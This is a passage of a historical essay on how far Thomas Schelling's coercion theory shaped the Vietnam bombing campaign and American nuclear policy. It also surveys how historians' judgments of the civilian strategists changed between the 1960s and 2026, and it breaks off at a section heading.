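President Johnson kept nuclear weapons out of Vietnam, but from March 1965 to October 1968 American aircraft bombed the communist North with conventional weapons in a campaign called Rolling Thunder. Johnson wanted North Vietnam's government in Hanoi to stop supplying and directing the guerrillas in South Vietnam, whom the Americans called the Viet Cong. The first raids were small and limited to the southern part of North Vietnam. Later raids moved towards Hanoi, but the campaign did not make the government give up the war. Clodfelter (2015), a historian of air power, estimates that Rolling Thunder and two shorter campaigns in 1972 dropped a million tons of bombs on the North.

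Many critics have blamed Schelling for the way Johnson bombed Vietnam. When Schelling won the Nobel Prize in 2005, the journalist Fred Kaplan wrote in Slate that he had played a "crucial role" in the strategies of "controlled escalation" and "punitive bombing". Johnson and McNamara adopted Schelling's concept in early 1964, according to the article's opening, which appears in History News Network's *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War*. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005) replied that another critic had misread Schelling and exaggerated his part in the war. Gavin's *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* mostly agrees with Kaplan, arguing that the Johnson administration applied Schelling's belief in measured bombing through the plans of his friend John McNaughton.

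McNaughton and Schelling became friends in Paris in the late 1940s, while both were working on the Marshall Plan. *Some Like it Cold* (Sent 2006) recounts that Nitze offered Schelling a job as his arms control deputy at the Pentagon in the winter of 1960–61. Schelling turned it down, recommended McNaughton, who was then a law professor at Harvard, and promised to advise him. By the summer of 1964 McNaughton was an assistant secretary of defense and McNamara's closest aide on Vietnam, which gave Schelling a route into the government's planning for the war.

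### What McNaughton wrote

On 22 May 1964 McGeorge Bundy told Johnson that McNaughton was preparing a plan for graduated action against North Vietnam. Its theory was to "strike to hurt but not to destroy", so that Hanoi would change its mind about intervening in the South. Schelling made the same distinction between hurting an enemy and destroying his forces in *Arms and Influence*, published in 1966. Officials could have read it before then, because Jervis says Schelling wrote much of the first draft as a top secret government report.

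A fuller plan followed on 3 September. Teaching American History's *Draft of Plan of Action for South Vietnam* (1964) prints it without an author, but Time's *Pentagon Papers* names McNaughton as the drafter. He proposed South Vietnamese air attacks on the supply trails in Laos, moving gradually towards the North Vietnamese border, as well as coastal raids and patrols by American destroyers. He intended these actions to cause "increasing apprehension" in Hanoi and to provoke a military response that would give the United States good grounds to escalate if it wished. The bombing could then grow in a "crescendo", moving from southern targets to northern ones and from supply routes to industry.

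By 24 March 1965, three weeks into Rolling Thunder, McNaughton was gloomier. In a first draft for McNamara (Hostos Community College, *Proposed Course of Action re Vietnam*, 1965), he divided American aims into percentages: 70 per cent to avoid a humiliating defeat that would damage the country's reputation as a guarantor, 20 to keep territory out of Chinese hands, and 10 to give the South Vietnamese a better life. He called the bombing a "program of progressive military pressure" and outlined one or two days of heavy raids a week, which would grow heavier or move closer to Hanoi and China. He wanted the enemy to know that American aims were limited but to think the programme relentless, so any plan to stop escalating had to stay secret.

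Much of this resembles Schelling's work, including the use of pain to change a decision, the reassurance about limited aims, and the concern for reputation. But neither document mentions him, and parts of both conflict with his theory. McNaughton wanted a scenario "capable of being turned off at any time". In *Arms and Influence* Schelling wrote that the ideal compellent action would stop automatically when the opponent complied, and that the side that began it could not stop it before then. McNaughton also listed "flash points", such as a first fight with Chinese aircraft, and looked for ways to postpone them. In Schelling's theory, brinkmanship works by frightening the opponent with the danger of such clashes. McNaughton's programme was therefore closer to Schelling's ideas about measured punishment than to his ideas about shared risk.

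In *Tempered by war* (2022), the historians Basha i Novosejt and McNulty draw on McNaughton's recently recovered diaries. They conclude that he turned to Schelling's ideas, not to the military, to deal with Vietnam. They think he was at first optimistic about bombing as a signal and later joined the administration's dissenters. Their judgment is the best support for the charge against Schelling because they knew McNaughton's private opinions as well as his official papers.

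### The conversation about bombing

Kaplan described a meeting between Schelling and McNaughton in his 1983 book *The Wizards of Armageddon*, and Sent summarises his account. McNaughton asked what kind of bombing would make Hanoi understand the American message and act on it. In Kaplan's telling, they also asked what the United States should want North Vietnam to stop doing, how Washington would know that it had stopped, and what would prevent it from starting again after the bombing ended. They found no convincing answers. Schelling's only firm advice was that the campaign should last no more than a few weeks.

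McNaughton died in a plane crash in July 1967, so the story probably came from Schelling or from someone he had told. The date of the conversation is also uncertain. Sent puts the adoption of Schelling's ideas after the clashes in the Gulf of Tonkin in August 1964, while Kaplan's article puts it early that year. If the two men talked before May, Schelling may have helped shape the plan Bundy described to Johnson, but if they talked in the autumn, McNaughton was asking for help with a plan he already had.

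Either way, the story supports only part of Kaplan's charge. It is good evidence that McNaughton consulted Schelling about bombing. But in it Schelling can't say what the United States should demand through the bombing, and he advises a short campaign, whereas Rolling Thunder lasted 44 months.

### Other reasons for bombing slowly

Johnson's advisers had several reasons for bombing gradually that did not come from Schelling. Jervis argues that the government limited the bombing mainly to contain foreign criticism and to reduce the danger that China would enter the war, as it had in Korea in 1950. He adds that, according to declassified records, Johnson lacked confidence and thought more crudely than Schelling's theory required. Any hope Johnson had of winning came from knowing that the United States was stronger than North Vietnam.

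The fear of China needs some qualification. In November 1964, a working group reviewing Vietnam policy saw very little likelihood that China or the Soviet Union would intervene if the United States adopted the pressures under discussion, according to *Military Pressures Against NVN*. That study is part of the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the war that McNamara commissioned in 1967. But those pressures were limited, and the estimate does not show what the group expected if the Air Force bombed everything it wanted to. McNaughton's list of flash points four months later included the first strikes near China and the first pursuit of Chinese aircraft across the border, so the people choosing targets did worry about China.

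Divided advice also produced gradualism. The working group began with three options. Option A continued existing policy, including prompt reprisals for attacks on American forces. Option B added sustained bombing, and option C added a more modest campaign meant to bring Hanoi to negotiations. The State Department's *Proceedings of the NSC Working Group on Vietnam, November 1–December 7* records that William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a senior State Department official, drafted a summary of the options with McNaughton. Over the month the options became more alike, until all three included pressure on the North and none offered realistic terms for talks.

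On 1 December Johnson approved a first phase of slightly increased activity and accepted gradually escalating air strikes in principle. The Pentagon Papers describe the recommendation as a lowest common denominator with no shared reason behind it. The Joint Chiefs wanted to destroy the North's capacity to support the war. McNamara's civilian advisers and most of the State Department wanted a "slow squeeze". General Maxwell Taylor, by then the ambassador in Saigon, hoped that bombing would raise South Vietnamese morale. Walt Rostow wanted to send a clear signal of American resolve to Hanoi and Beijing. Rostow had attended Schelling's arms control seminar in 1960, but Basha i Novosejt and McNulty trace his faith in air power to his experience picking bombing targets in the Second World War.

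The Pentagon historians offered two explanations for why officials chose such small measures to pursue a large aim. One was that some officials believed "carefully calculated doses of force" would bring predictable responses from Hanoi, the belief critics attribute to Schelling. The other was that officials had run out of alternatives, and bombing would keep the South Vietnamese government afloat and show that the United States had tried. The historians thought both could be true. By January 1965, William Bundy saw only a "faint hope" that bombing would really improve the situation.

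McNaughton's September plan put off any serious escalation until November or December, after the presidential election, because the government would have too little time to answer critics before the vote. Johnson was running as the candidate of restraint against Barry Goldwater, who wanted a more aggressive war.

### The war games

The Pentagon had also used war games to test the idea of bombing North Vietnam. The Joint War Games Agency, for which Schelling had run exercises in the Pentagon basement in 1961, held one on 6–9 April 1964. The agency's summary of its *Sigma I-64 Final Report* describes three teams of about fifteen players each, drawn from the government, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. A second game followed in late summer, a few months before the bombing began (Kempster, *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, Los Angeles Times, 1985).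 According to the Hoover Institution, players in the series included McGeorge Bundy, LeMay and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

One game's director concluded that North Vietnam "could absorb any quantity of punishment" that South Vietnam could then inflict by air and commando raids, and keep fighting. War on the Rocks quotes the remark as a warning about the bombing, though it concerned South Vietnam's small forces, not the American air force. In the Hoover Institution's summary, the games as a whole did project that American bombing would fail and that a long, costly war would follow, but there is little evidence that they influenced policy.

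The games weaken the claim that Schelling's theory blinded officials to the danger. Some of the most senior people in the government took part in them, and went ahead with the bombing even though a method Schelling had helped bring into the Pentagon had produced a warning. The intelligence agencies had told the working group much the same, doubting that bombing would break Hanoi's will.

### What Schelling wrote about the bombing

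Schelling praised the early air strikes rather than treating them as a misuse of his ideas. In August 1964 Johnson bombed North Vietnamese naval bases after two reported attacks on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. In *Arms and Influence* Schelling admired how well the reprisal fitted the offence and called it "an expressive bit of repartee". Historians now accept that the second attack never happened, so Johnson was retaliating partly for something North Vietnam had not done. Schelling could not have known this when he wrote, but McNaughton had seen the danger of a false alarm at the time. Basha i Novosejt and McNulty recount that he pressed the commanders for better information while word came in that bad weather and overeager sonar operators might explain the reported attack.

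In the same book, Schelling considered coercing China with Rolling Thunder as the model. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* quotes him as calling this "translating the North Vietnamese campaign to China". He was analysing the possibility, not recommending it. Still, he was considering how to extend the method a year into the bombing, although he had reportedly thought the bombing should be given a few weeks.

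### Whether the theory failed

Rolling Thunder was an attempt at compellence, using force to make an opponent stop what it is doing, and Schelling had explained why compellence is difficult. The United States demanded that Hanoi stop sending men and supplies down hidden trails and make the Viet Cong stop fighting, which was hard to do and harder to verify. The intelligence agencies judged that the basic strength of the insurgency lay in the South, and McNaughton doubted that the Viet Cong would obey Hanoi if Hanoi gave in. He thought North Vietnam would probably comply only in part, and proposed that the United States judge compliance for itself and carry out occasional strikes if that happened.

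Some invented figures show how a heavier threat can fail if Hanoi doubts that giving in would end the bombing. Suppose Hanoi counts giving up the war as a loss of 40 and each month of bombing as a loss of 2, and expects the Americans to tire after a year. Holding out means a loss of 24, so Hanoi should hold out. If the Americans double the bombing, that loss rises to 48 and giving in becomes the better choice. But if Hanoi also thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the bombing would continue even if it gave in, the expected loss from giving in is 40 plus a fifth of 48, or about 50, and Hanoi should hold out again.

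Hanoi also missed or rejected the signals. In December 1964 American aircraft began attacking supply routes in Laos as a first step in the new pressure, flying two four-aircraft missions a week. According to the Pentagon Papers, the North Vietnamese apparently did not distinguish these raids from those of the Laotian air force until well into January. In May 1965 Johnson stopped the bombing of the North for five days. In Cooper's account in *When Narratives Clash*, Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, later compared the pause to a phone call that Hanoi had failed to pick up, though Hanoi may have understood the message and disliked the terms.

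The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* lists five purposes for the bombing, which rose and fell in importance: reducing infiltration, increasing Hanoi's losses, breaking its will, affecting negotiations and improving morale in the South. A raid on a bridge could serve any of them, so North Vietnamese leaders had no way to tell whether it was meant as a warning or simply to destroy the bridge.

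The two governments also cared unequally about the result. Hanoi was fighting to unify its own country under its rule, while McNaughton, in his percentages, ranked American reputation far above anything in Vietnam. In Schelling's basic model of a crisis, the side that would lose more by giving way should outlast the other. The Pentagon historians thought the administration had seriously underestimated Hanoi's commitment. Officials had expected quick results, but their optimism began to fade after a month without a response, according to the Pentagon Papers as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

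Many officers concluded instead that the bombing failed because it was gradual. LeMay, who wanted to threaten to bomb the North "back into the Stone Age", had retired as head of the Air Force a month before the first Rolling Thunder raids, according to a Department of Defense publication. Gradual escalation did give the North time to build air defences and disperse its supplies, but a sudden heavy attack would have faced most of the same difficulties. An analyst quoted by the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2017) judged the North "essentially immune to coercion with air power" in the Johnson years, partly because it could repair damage quickly.

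The bombing of 1972, the usual counterexample, does not show that heavier bombing would have won Johnson what he demanded in 1965. Clodfelter, in *Air Power and Limited War*, found that the three air campaigns against the North differed significantly in their political effect and that Rolling Thunder achieved little. But by 1972 Nixon was asking for much less than Johnson had. He was withdrawing American troops, and in January 1973 he accepted an agreement that left North Vietnamese soldiers in the South. Hanoi was also fighting with tanks and artillery by then, which needed far more fuel and ammunition than guerrillas did.

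Most of the failure therefore fits Schelling's own account of why compellence is hard, though that only partly defends him. He advised governments to compare the pain they could inflict with the value their opponent placed on resisting, but gave them no way to measure that value before the bombing started. His theory can fit the result whether a campaign succeeds or fails, since a failure can be blamed on too small a threat or too vague a promise. McNaughton needed to know whether bombing would work against Hanoi, and by Kaplan's account Schelling could not tell him.

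There is strong evidence that McNaughton knew Schelling's ideas and fairly good evidence that he used something like them, but only weak evidence that they changed what the United States did. Without Schelling, Johnson would still have faced a collapsing ally, Joint Chiefs who wanted to bomb, and a fear of fighting China. He would probably have bombed the North, and probably in steps. Schelling's ideas may have made the steps look more like a strategy than they were.

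### The break with Kissinger, May 1970

On 30 April 1970 Nixon announced that American troops had entered Cambodia to attack communist bases there. On 8 May Schelling led a group of Harvard professors to Washington to protest. Most of them had worked for the government, including Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, and Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency who had served Truman. Kinsley followed them for the Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, and described the trip in *Twelve Professors Visit Washington*. They met senators and officials and urged Congress to restrain the president. Neustadt said most of them would have found that horrifying three weeks earlier.

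The most important visit was lunch with Kissinger, who was on leave from Harvard and had been closer to Schelling than to anyone else in the group. Schelling told him they were speaking to him only as a channel to the president. He compared the group to a man who sees a monster through a window while the person beside him looks through the same window and sees nothing. Either Nixon had not understood that he was invading another country, Schelling said, or he had, and the group did not know which was scarier. Francis Bator, who had been Johnson's deputy national security adviser, warned that hawks in Moscow could now say that Americans "occasionally go nuts", and asked what that would do to the arms talks. Nixon had tried to create that impression with his secret nuclear alert seven months earlier.

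Kissinger asked to speak off the record, and the professors refused. He told them he understood their concern, could have explained the decision to their satisfaction in private, and that Nixon had not abandoned his timetable for withdrawal. Schelling said afterwards that the meeting had moved him deeply but that he did not know whether it had made any difference. Nixon withdrew American ground troops from Cambodia by the end of June, as he had promised before the professors arrived.

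Schelling objected to the invasion of Cambodia and to how Nixon had decided on it, apparently without properly consulting his secretaries of state and defense. He told one senator that Nixon's action was at least as bad as Johnson's, but Kinsley does not record him discussing his own advice on the earlier bombing. Sent criticises him for never publicly reflecting on his part in the bombing.

The protest ended the kind of access that had put Schelling's Berlin paper in front of Kennedy. That evening Neustadt said that many of the group would have to decide whether to resign their government consultancies. According to Sent, Schelling was among the Harvard scholars who did resign, and so he lost his access to classified information. Halperin, his co-author on arms control, resigned as a consultant to Kissinger's staff over the same invasion, The Harvard Crimson reported. When American forces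 raided North Vietnam again that November, Schelling told The Harvard Crimson, "It depresses me, but I was afraid of it all along" (*Faculty Members Hit Recent Vietnam Move*, 1970).

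## How historians' judgments changed, 1964–2026

By the time Schelling confronted Kissinger in 1970, other scholars had been attacking the civilian strategists for years. These critics assumed that the strategists had great power over American policy. From the early 1980s, historians read the military's records and found much less evidence of that power. Several later writers have looked for the strategists' influence in the language that officials and scholars use to discuss nuclear war.

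### The critics of the 1960s

Anatol Rapoport, a Russian-born mathematician at the University of Michigan, ran laboratory experiments on the prisoner's dilemma and knew game theory as well as most people at RAND. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) he made a scientific objection and a moral one. To choose between risky actions by calculation, one needs the probability of each outcome and a number for how good or bad it is. An insurance company can estimate probabilities from past fires, but a nuclear strategist has no past nuclear wars to count, so he has to invent his figures. Correct arithmetic then makes the invented figures look like knowledge. This objection applies to any calculation of how much risk of war a government should run over Berlin.

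Rapoport objected on moral grounds that strategic thinking is concerned only with which move will work against the opponent. He thought that people who spend their lives on that question stop asking whether they have any right to kill millions of people. In his view, they should have learned caution from game theory, because in the prisoner's dilemma two players who each reason correctly for themselves both end up worse off than two who trust each other.

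The political scientist Philip Green complained in *Deadly Logic* (1966) that the strategists passed off political choices as science. An analyst who works out the cheapest way to destroy a given share of Soviet industry has already assumed that the United States should threaten to do it, and has ruled out disarmament. Green thought that citizens should decide such matters and that the mathematics discouraged them from trying. Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, replied to the critics in 1968 that strategists assume only that states can organise violence, and that states would keep this ability even after total disarmament.

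An essay in The New York Review of Books in April 1967 called the strategists "the mentors to generals, the advisers to statesmen". The essayist suggested that without their carefully graded steps of escalation, officials might never have thought they could fight in Vietnam without risking war with Russia or China. But he prefaced this with "one might suspect" and named no official who had reasoned that way. His most striking evidence was a footnote in which Brodie, a leading strategist, wrote that "imaginative use of special types of nuclear weapons" earlier in the war might have gone far towards defeating the Viet Cong. The government did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam.

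The critics could not see the secret war plans, so they judged the strategists' influence by their jobs, contracts and fame. Rapoport's point about invented probabilities holds whether or not any president used one. But showing that the strategists had corrupted policy requires evidence that policy followed their ideas, and in the 1960s hardly anyone outside the government could have supplied it. Moral critics have continued to single out Schelling's arguments for rebuttal. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *The Extortionist's Doctrine* begins with General Lee Butler, a former head of the Strategic Air Command who denounced deterrence in 1998, then turns to Schelling for "the most comprehensive case for deterrence".

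### The strategists at the centre of the story

Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) put the RAND circle at the center of the history of American nuclear policy. Kaplan, a journalist with a doctorate in political science, interviewed many of the strategists and obtained secret papers under the Freedom of Information Act. This let him trace an idea from a RAND study to a briefing to an official's desk. The story of General Power walking out on Kaufmann comes from his book.

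McNamara's first months in office are the best evidence for this view. In the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck* (1994), the historian David Alan Rosenberg confirms the main facts, though he thinks the strategists mattered much less. McNamara arrived inclined towards a small force that would deter by threatening cities, and he had little faith in counterforce. A briefing in Omaha convinced him that SIOP-62 would be very hard to change. He then heard RAND's plan for sparing cities, was "very impressed", and had consultants write it into a draft of national policy. This comes close to proving influence, because he changed his position after hearing the advice, and did so against the wishes of the Strategic Air Command. But by 1963 he was stressing assured destruction instead.

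Kaplan concluded that the strategists had tried and failed to bring order to nuclear war. His reliance on interviews still favoured them, since people tend to remember the meetings where they spoke and know little about the ones they missed. His later book *The Bomb* (2020) centres on presidents and generals. A reviewer quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing a Review of Kaplan and Another Kaplan* says that American strategy "came together as a product of competing bureaucratic interests". Kaplan's books therefore moved in the same direction as the scholarship.

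### What the military records showed

Rosenberg wrote in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), published the same year as Kaplan's first book, that historians were beginning to rewrite the early history of nuclear policy from newly available documents. One of these was a set of notes that a naval officer, Captain William Moore, took at a Strategic Air Command briefing in March 1954. MacKenzie, in *Nuclear War Planning and Strategies of Nuclear Coercion*, describes the charts Moore saw, which showed the bombers as heavy lines and the bombs as "pretty stars". Moore's impression was that Russia would be "a smoking, radiating ruin at the end of two hours". In the discussion afterwards, an officer in the audience asked LeMay how this fitted the stated policy that the United States would not strike first. The question shows how far plans had diverged from policy years before Kaufmann or Schelling advised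 anyone on targeting.

Rosenberg attributed the growth of the war plans mainly to a lack of civilian direction. He found that the government had no detailed policy on how to use nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1974. In 1948 the National Security Council adopted NSC 30, which left the decision to use the weapons to the president and the planning to the military. The planners then followed their own rules. In August 1950 the Joint Chiefs gave first priority to Soviet forces that could deliver an atomic bomb, which made airfields targets, and by 1955 the planners had identified about 960 of them.

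At three weapons per target, as in the earlier example of 90 per cent assurance, the airfields alone would have required 2,880 weapons, but the entire American stockpile in 1955 was 2,280. Such a shortage justified building more bombs, which let planners cover more targets, and as intelligence improved, they kept finding more. This process did not depend on a theory of deterrence. In 1948 the planners expected to kill 2.7 million people with 133 bombs. By 1955 they expected 60 million deaths. Between 1959 and 1961 the stockpile grew from 12,305 weapons to more than 23,000.

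Rosenberg also found officers proposing ideas that are usually credited to civilians. In October 1953 Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, suggested using nuclear weapons gradually, first against the forces attacking the United States or its allies. Eisenhower preferred to keep the existing policy. In the late 1950s, while Schelling was writing *The Strategy of Conflict*, Navy planners wanted to hold Polaris missiles back and fire them selectively to "apply political coercion". According to Rosenberg, the structure of NSAM 109, the Berlin guidance of October 1961, also came from the military, through a Pentagon study that the Army staff had begun before Kennedy took office. That weakens the case for crediting Schelling with the demonstration strike in the guidance, though it does not show who added that step.

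His argument works best for the years before 1961. After that, McNamara's office took over stating how many nuclear weapons the country needed. The Chiefs' 1961 requirements would have doubled the stockpile to about 46,000 by the end of the decade, but it levelled off at about 32,500 in the mid-1960s. Charles Hitch, who ran McNamara's budget, had been RAND's chief economist and brought its methods of comparing costs with him. Rosenberg wrote that nuclear strategy consists of "concrete decisions regarding war plans, budgets, forces, and deployments". By that definition, the men from RAND probably had a considerable effect, but through budgeting rather than theories of bargaining.

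The targets also changed somewhat. *Should Strategic Studies Survive?* (Betts 1997) credits the political scientist Scott Sagan with correcting both the "layman's myth" that mutual assured destruction was American strategy and the "expert's myth" that nothing about the war plans ever changed. Readers of Rosenberg can easily believe the second, because SIOP-63 was much less flexible than McNamara made it sound in his speeches. A critic called its choices "five options for massive retaliation". But the plan did allow a president to spare Moscow's military and government centres so that there would be someone to negotiate with, an option SIOP-62 had not been designed to provide.

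### Theorists without an answer and presidents who did not ask

Trachtenberg took the strategists' ideas more seriously than Rosenberg did and criticized them more harshly. In *Strategic Thought in America, 1952-1966*, he described a "basic tension" in their work: all-out war was absurd once both superpowers had hydrogen bombs that could survive an attack, but the strategists still wanted the threat of it to protect Berlin and much else. They tried to resolve it with limited war, counterforce and controlled escalation, but each either led back to all-out war or gave up the threat. By 1966, the year of *Arms and Influence*, they had run out of new answers. *Rethinking the Bomb* reports that Trachtenberg also found their analysis often "apolitical in substance" and "ahistorical in method".

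If this is right, officials could not simply have applied the theory, because it gave no basis for choosing between the two sides of the tension. An official who wanted arms control and one who wanted nuclear threats could both find support in Schelling's work. Some of the strategists came to similar conclusions. Late in 1971 Brodie published "Why Were We So (Strategically) Wrong?" Field finds that by the end of the 1960s the leading analysts had begun to lose faith in game theory as a guide to nuclear problems. Betts adds that theories of deterrence had multiplied while the study of how wars are fought lagged behind.

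Trachtenberg's date marks the end of the first generation's inventiveness, but their influence lasted longer because ideas often reach governments late. The treaty of 1972 and the limited options of 1974 both relied on arguments that strategists had worked out before 1966.

Gavin shifted attention to presidents in *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019). He separates four histories that writers tend to treat as one: what the strategists thought, what governments said in public, what the armed forces bought and planned, and what presidents intended. He considers the last the most important and the most obscure. McNamara once told Rosenberg much the same: "The President alone determines how nuclear war will be fought". Gavin calls the story of the wizards "at best, overstated and misleading".

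Rosenberg's account of a briefing on 18 August 1962 illustrates his point. A briefer was taking Kennedy through the finer points of the nuclear stages in the Berlin plans when Kennedy interrupted to say that in a European war he supposed "we will have no choice but to use nuclear weapons". The staff had spent a year refining these distinctions, but Kennedy, who alone could order the strikes, seemed to doubt that they would matter.

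Gavin argues more broadly that American governments did not behave as the theory of mutual vulnerability predicts. A country content with being able to retaliate would have kept a small arsenal, ignored missile defence and worried less about its allies getting the bomb. The United States instead spent heavily in pursuit of nuclear superiority and worked with the Soviet Union to keep its own allies from getting nuclear weapons. This is strong evidence against the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis, who developed the theory most fully. It is weaker evidence against Schelling, because half of his work was about using nuclear risk to protect distant allies, which is what the government was trying to do.

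By 2026 Gavin sounded less dismissive. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* he writes that Schelling's ideas about stability and coercion both "shaped America's nuclear statecraft". He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant in 2019 only that the strategists did not transform policy by themselves. A note to the 2026 essay quotes a 1983 interview in which Nitze called sending messages with nuclear weapons "perverse" and "a way not to think, promoted by academics". Nitze had led the work on the Berlin options, which suggests that an official could plan for a demonstration strike and still despise the theory behind it.

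### Advice as justification

Bruce Kuklick, a historian at the University of Pennsylvania, made the most sweeping case against the strategists in *Blind Oracles* (2006). He argued that intellectuals mostly supplied reasons for what officials already wanted to do. He wrote that the intellectuals professed deep understanding but "groped in the dark", and that their ideas "had little causal impact". The book covers the RAND analysts, university scholars of foreign policy, and intellectuals who held office, such as Kennan, Rostow and Kissinger.

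Kuklick's best evidence comes from the 1950s. According to a review of *Blind Oracles* in *Origins*, Eisenhower disliked abstract theory, and the Air Force generally ignored RAND's suggestions unless they supported a request for more money. Kuklick also examined what the intellectuals said after their policies failed. Those who had made the decisions about Vietnam later blamed large historical forces, and McNamara blamed a shortage of "social knowledge" that nobody could have supplied. People who use theories to excuse their decisions afterwards may well have used them to justify those decisions beforehand.

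Kuklick's thesis fits the 1960s less well. He thinks Kennedy's advisers misread the Cuban missile crisis as a victory for graduated pressure and then applied the lesson to Vietnam. If a mistaken theory shaped how officials fought the war, it had an effect. Kuklick therefore needs to explain how intellectuals could have done great harm in Vietnam if their ideas changed almost nothing. Perhaps they mattered when they held office but not when they wrote papers for others, in which case Schelling had little influence and Rostow had a good deal.

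The reviewer for Origins accepted most of the argument and objected mainly that the long passages on theory slow the book down. He also pointed out that Kuklick does not want governments to do without experts, since that would "leave decisions to habit, authority, or chance". Kuklick's conclusion is surprisingly mild, because if experts only decorate decisions that officials have already made, it is hard to see what a government would lose by dismissing them.

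Michael Desch's *Cult of the Irrelevant* (2019) started a similar argument about whether academic advice matters. Desch thinks Schelling had influence while he wrote as a policy analyst but went wrong when he relied on general models. His advice then either persuaded nobody or, in Vietnam, had "catastrophic consequences". Jackson summarizes the replies in *Book Review Roundtable*. Peter Dombrowski of the Naval War College objected that Desch's two main examples, Schelling and Rostow, both had enormous influence on policy, which made them odd choices for a book about irrelevance. But he also thinks policymakers mainly want research that supports what they already believe, which is close to Kuklick's view.

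### Originality and language

In *Thomas Schelling and the Nuclear Age* (2004), Robert Ayson, a New Zealand scholar of strategy, asked instead which ideas were Schelling's own. He concluded that Schelling had turned strategy into a kind of social science. Other writers had noticed that enemies share an interest in avoiding war, but Schelling built a general account of how people who depend on each other's choices reach stable results, drawing on economics, psychology and sociology as much as on game theory. Ayson's argument is persuasive about Schelling's books, and Wilson's later work on Schelling's economics mostly supports it.

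A government can ignore an original book, but originality affects what a historian can prove about influence. The idea of limited nuclear strikes fails Skinner's test, because officials could have found it elsewhere. The argument that a threat works by creating a danger nobody fully controls is much more distinctively Schelling's, so a document that used it would be better evidence. Kennedy's letter to Norstad comes fairly near when it mentions "great risks of escalation", but the phrase is too general to prove Schelling's influence.

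Historians of ideas have moved further from studying single decisions. In *The World the Game Theorists Made* (2015), Paul Erickson asks why game theory spread so widely when it solved so few of the problems the military had hoped it would. He argues that people adopted parts of it without accepting the whole theory. A psychologist could design an experiment around a two-by-two table, and a strategist could use the same table to describe Berlin. The table made the two situations look alike, and perhaps made people forget what it left out.

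Erickson's history also includes a case in which government influenced game theory, rather than the reverse. In the mid-1960s the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency paid a group of game theorists, including Robert Aumann, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, to study bargaining between governments that do not know each other's strength. The group produced some of the most important work in the field, and all three later won the Nobel prize, Aumann in the same year as Schelling. It is hard to trace any American negotiating position to their work for the agency.

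The political theorist S. M. Amadae makes larger claims. In *Rationalizing Capitalist Democracy* (2003), she traces RAND's methods from the Air Force into McNamara's Pentagon. In 1965 Johnson ordered civilian departments to budget the same way, and related ideas about rational choice spread through economics and political science. Notre Dame Magazine's *Professor Smith Goes to Washington* likewise names systems analysis, deterrence theory and nation-building as the three areas in which social science most directly affected policy. This part of Amadae's case rests on job changes and presidential orders, so it is fairly easy to check.

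In *Prisoners of Reason* (2016), S. M. Amadae argues that Schelling's kind of analysis also prepared the way for President Carter's nuclear policy. In 1980 Carter approved plans for a long, controlled nuclear war. Amadae reasons that in game theory a threat is credible only if its maker would want to carry it out. Destroying cities after deterrence has failed brings no benefit, so an official who accepts the theory will look for smaller attacks that he might actually order. Game theory may have influenced policy in this way, but the military had been targeting Soviet forces since 1950, and officials such as Kissinger had their own reasons for wanting smaller options.

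The word "stability" is the best example of influence through language. Analysts now routinely judge a new weapon by whether it is stabilizing, and they have begun to apply the test to cyber weapons and artificial intelligence. But *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* quotes the physicist James Acton, who found that supporters of the idea had never settled on a single definition. Analysts adopted the word as a way to praise or condemn weapons more than they adopted Schelling's model of two frightened governments. Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* calls the literature of strategic studies a "conceptual hegemon" that confronts any historian of nuclear policy. The armed forces still teach its authors, and the Army War College gave Schelling an episode in its podcast series on great strategists (Biddle and Granieri (2021), in *How Much for the Pen?*).

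Historians can easily overstate how much the strategists' vocabulary changed policy. American officials who talked constantly about stability in the 1970s and 1980s still bought missiles that threatened Soviet silos. To show that language changed a decision, a historian has to find officials who rejected a weapon or accepted a treaty because the prevailing vocabulary made the alternative hard to defend. The treaty limiting missile defence may be such a case, but Nixon's signature is weak evidence because he disliked the reasoning behind the limits.

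### Von Neumann in the same histories

Gavin's list of the great strategists in *Rethinking the Bomb* includes Brodie, Schelling and Wohlstetter, but not von Neumann. Von Neumann fits better in the history of what the armed forces built. Rosenberg's account of overkill depends throughout on weapons designers and hardly at all on theorists. Each hydrogen bomb needed less of the scarce nuclear material, which greatly sped up production, and lighter bombs made it practical to put them on missiles.

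New weapons also changed what strategists could sensibly propose. In the early 1950s the Strategic Air Command had few bombers and knew little about Soviet air defences, so it planned to swamp them by sending every bomber at once. Holding half of the bombers back would have put the other half in greater danger. A missile did not need the protection of a mass attack, and one in a submarine could wait for days. Rosenberg writes that the prospect of ballistic missiles led to both the Navy's plan for controlled retaliation and RAND's plan for sparing cities. Von Neumann's committee had helped to speed up the development of missiles, and so indirectly helped to make Kaufmann's and Schelling's ideas worth discussing.

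The evidence for this kind of influence is unusually good. Historians can compare the warhead weight and recommendations in the Teapot Committee's dated report with what the Air Force ordered a few weeks later. They have no similar evidence for the influence of game theory. According to Erickson, RAND's mathematicians kept to small tactical problems because larger ones were too complicated to write down as games they could solve.

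Kaplan suggested that game theory influenced policy less directly, by giving many intellectuals a rationale for the Cold War. In a zero-sum game, a player prepares for the opponent's best move. An analyst with that habit would plan for the worst attack the Soviet Union could make, even if another was more likely. Wohlstetter's study of the bomber bases looks rather like this, but his approach could have had other sources. He was a logician working with engineers, people had Pearl Harbor in mind, and officers had planned against the enemy's capabilities long before 1944. Field and Zagare disagree about whether game theory supports the attack on the Soviet Union that von Neumann wanted, but both know that presidents rejected it.

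### Disputes about facts and disputes about the word

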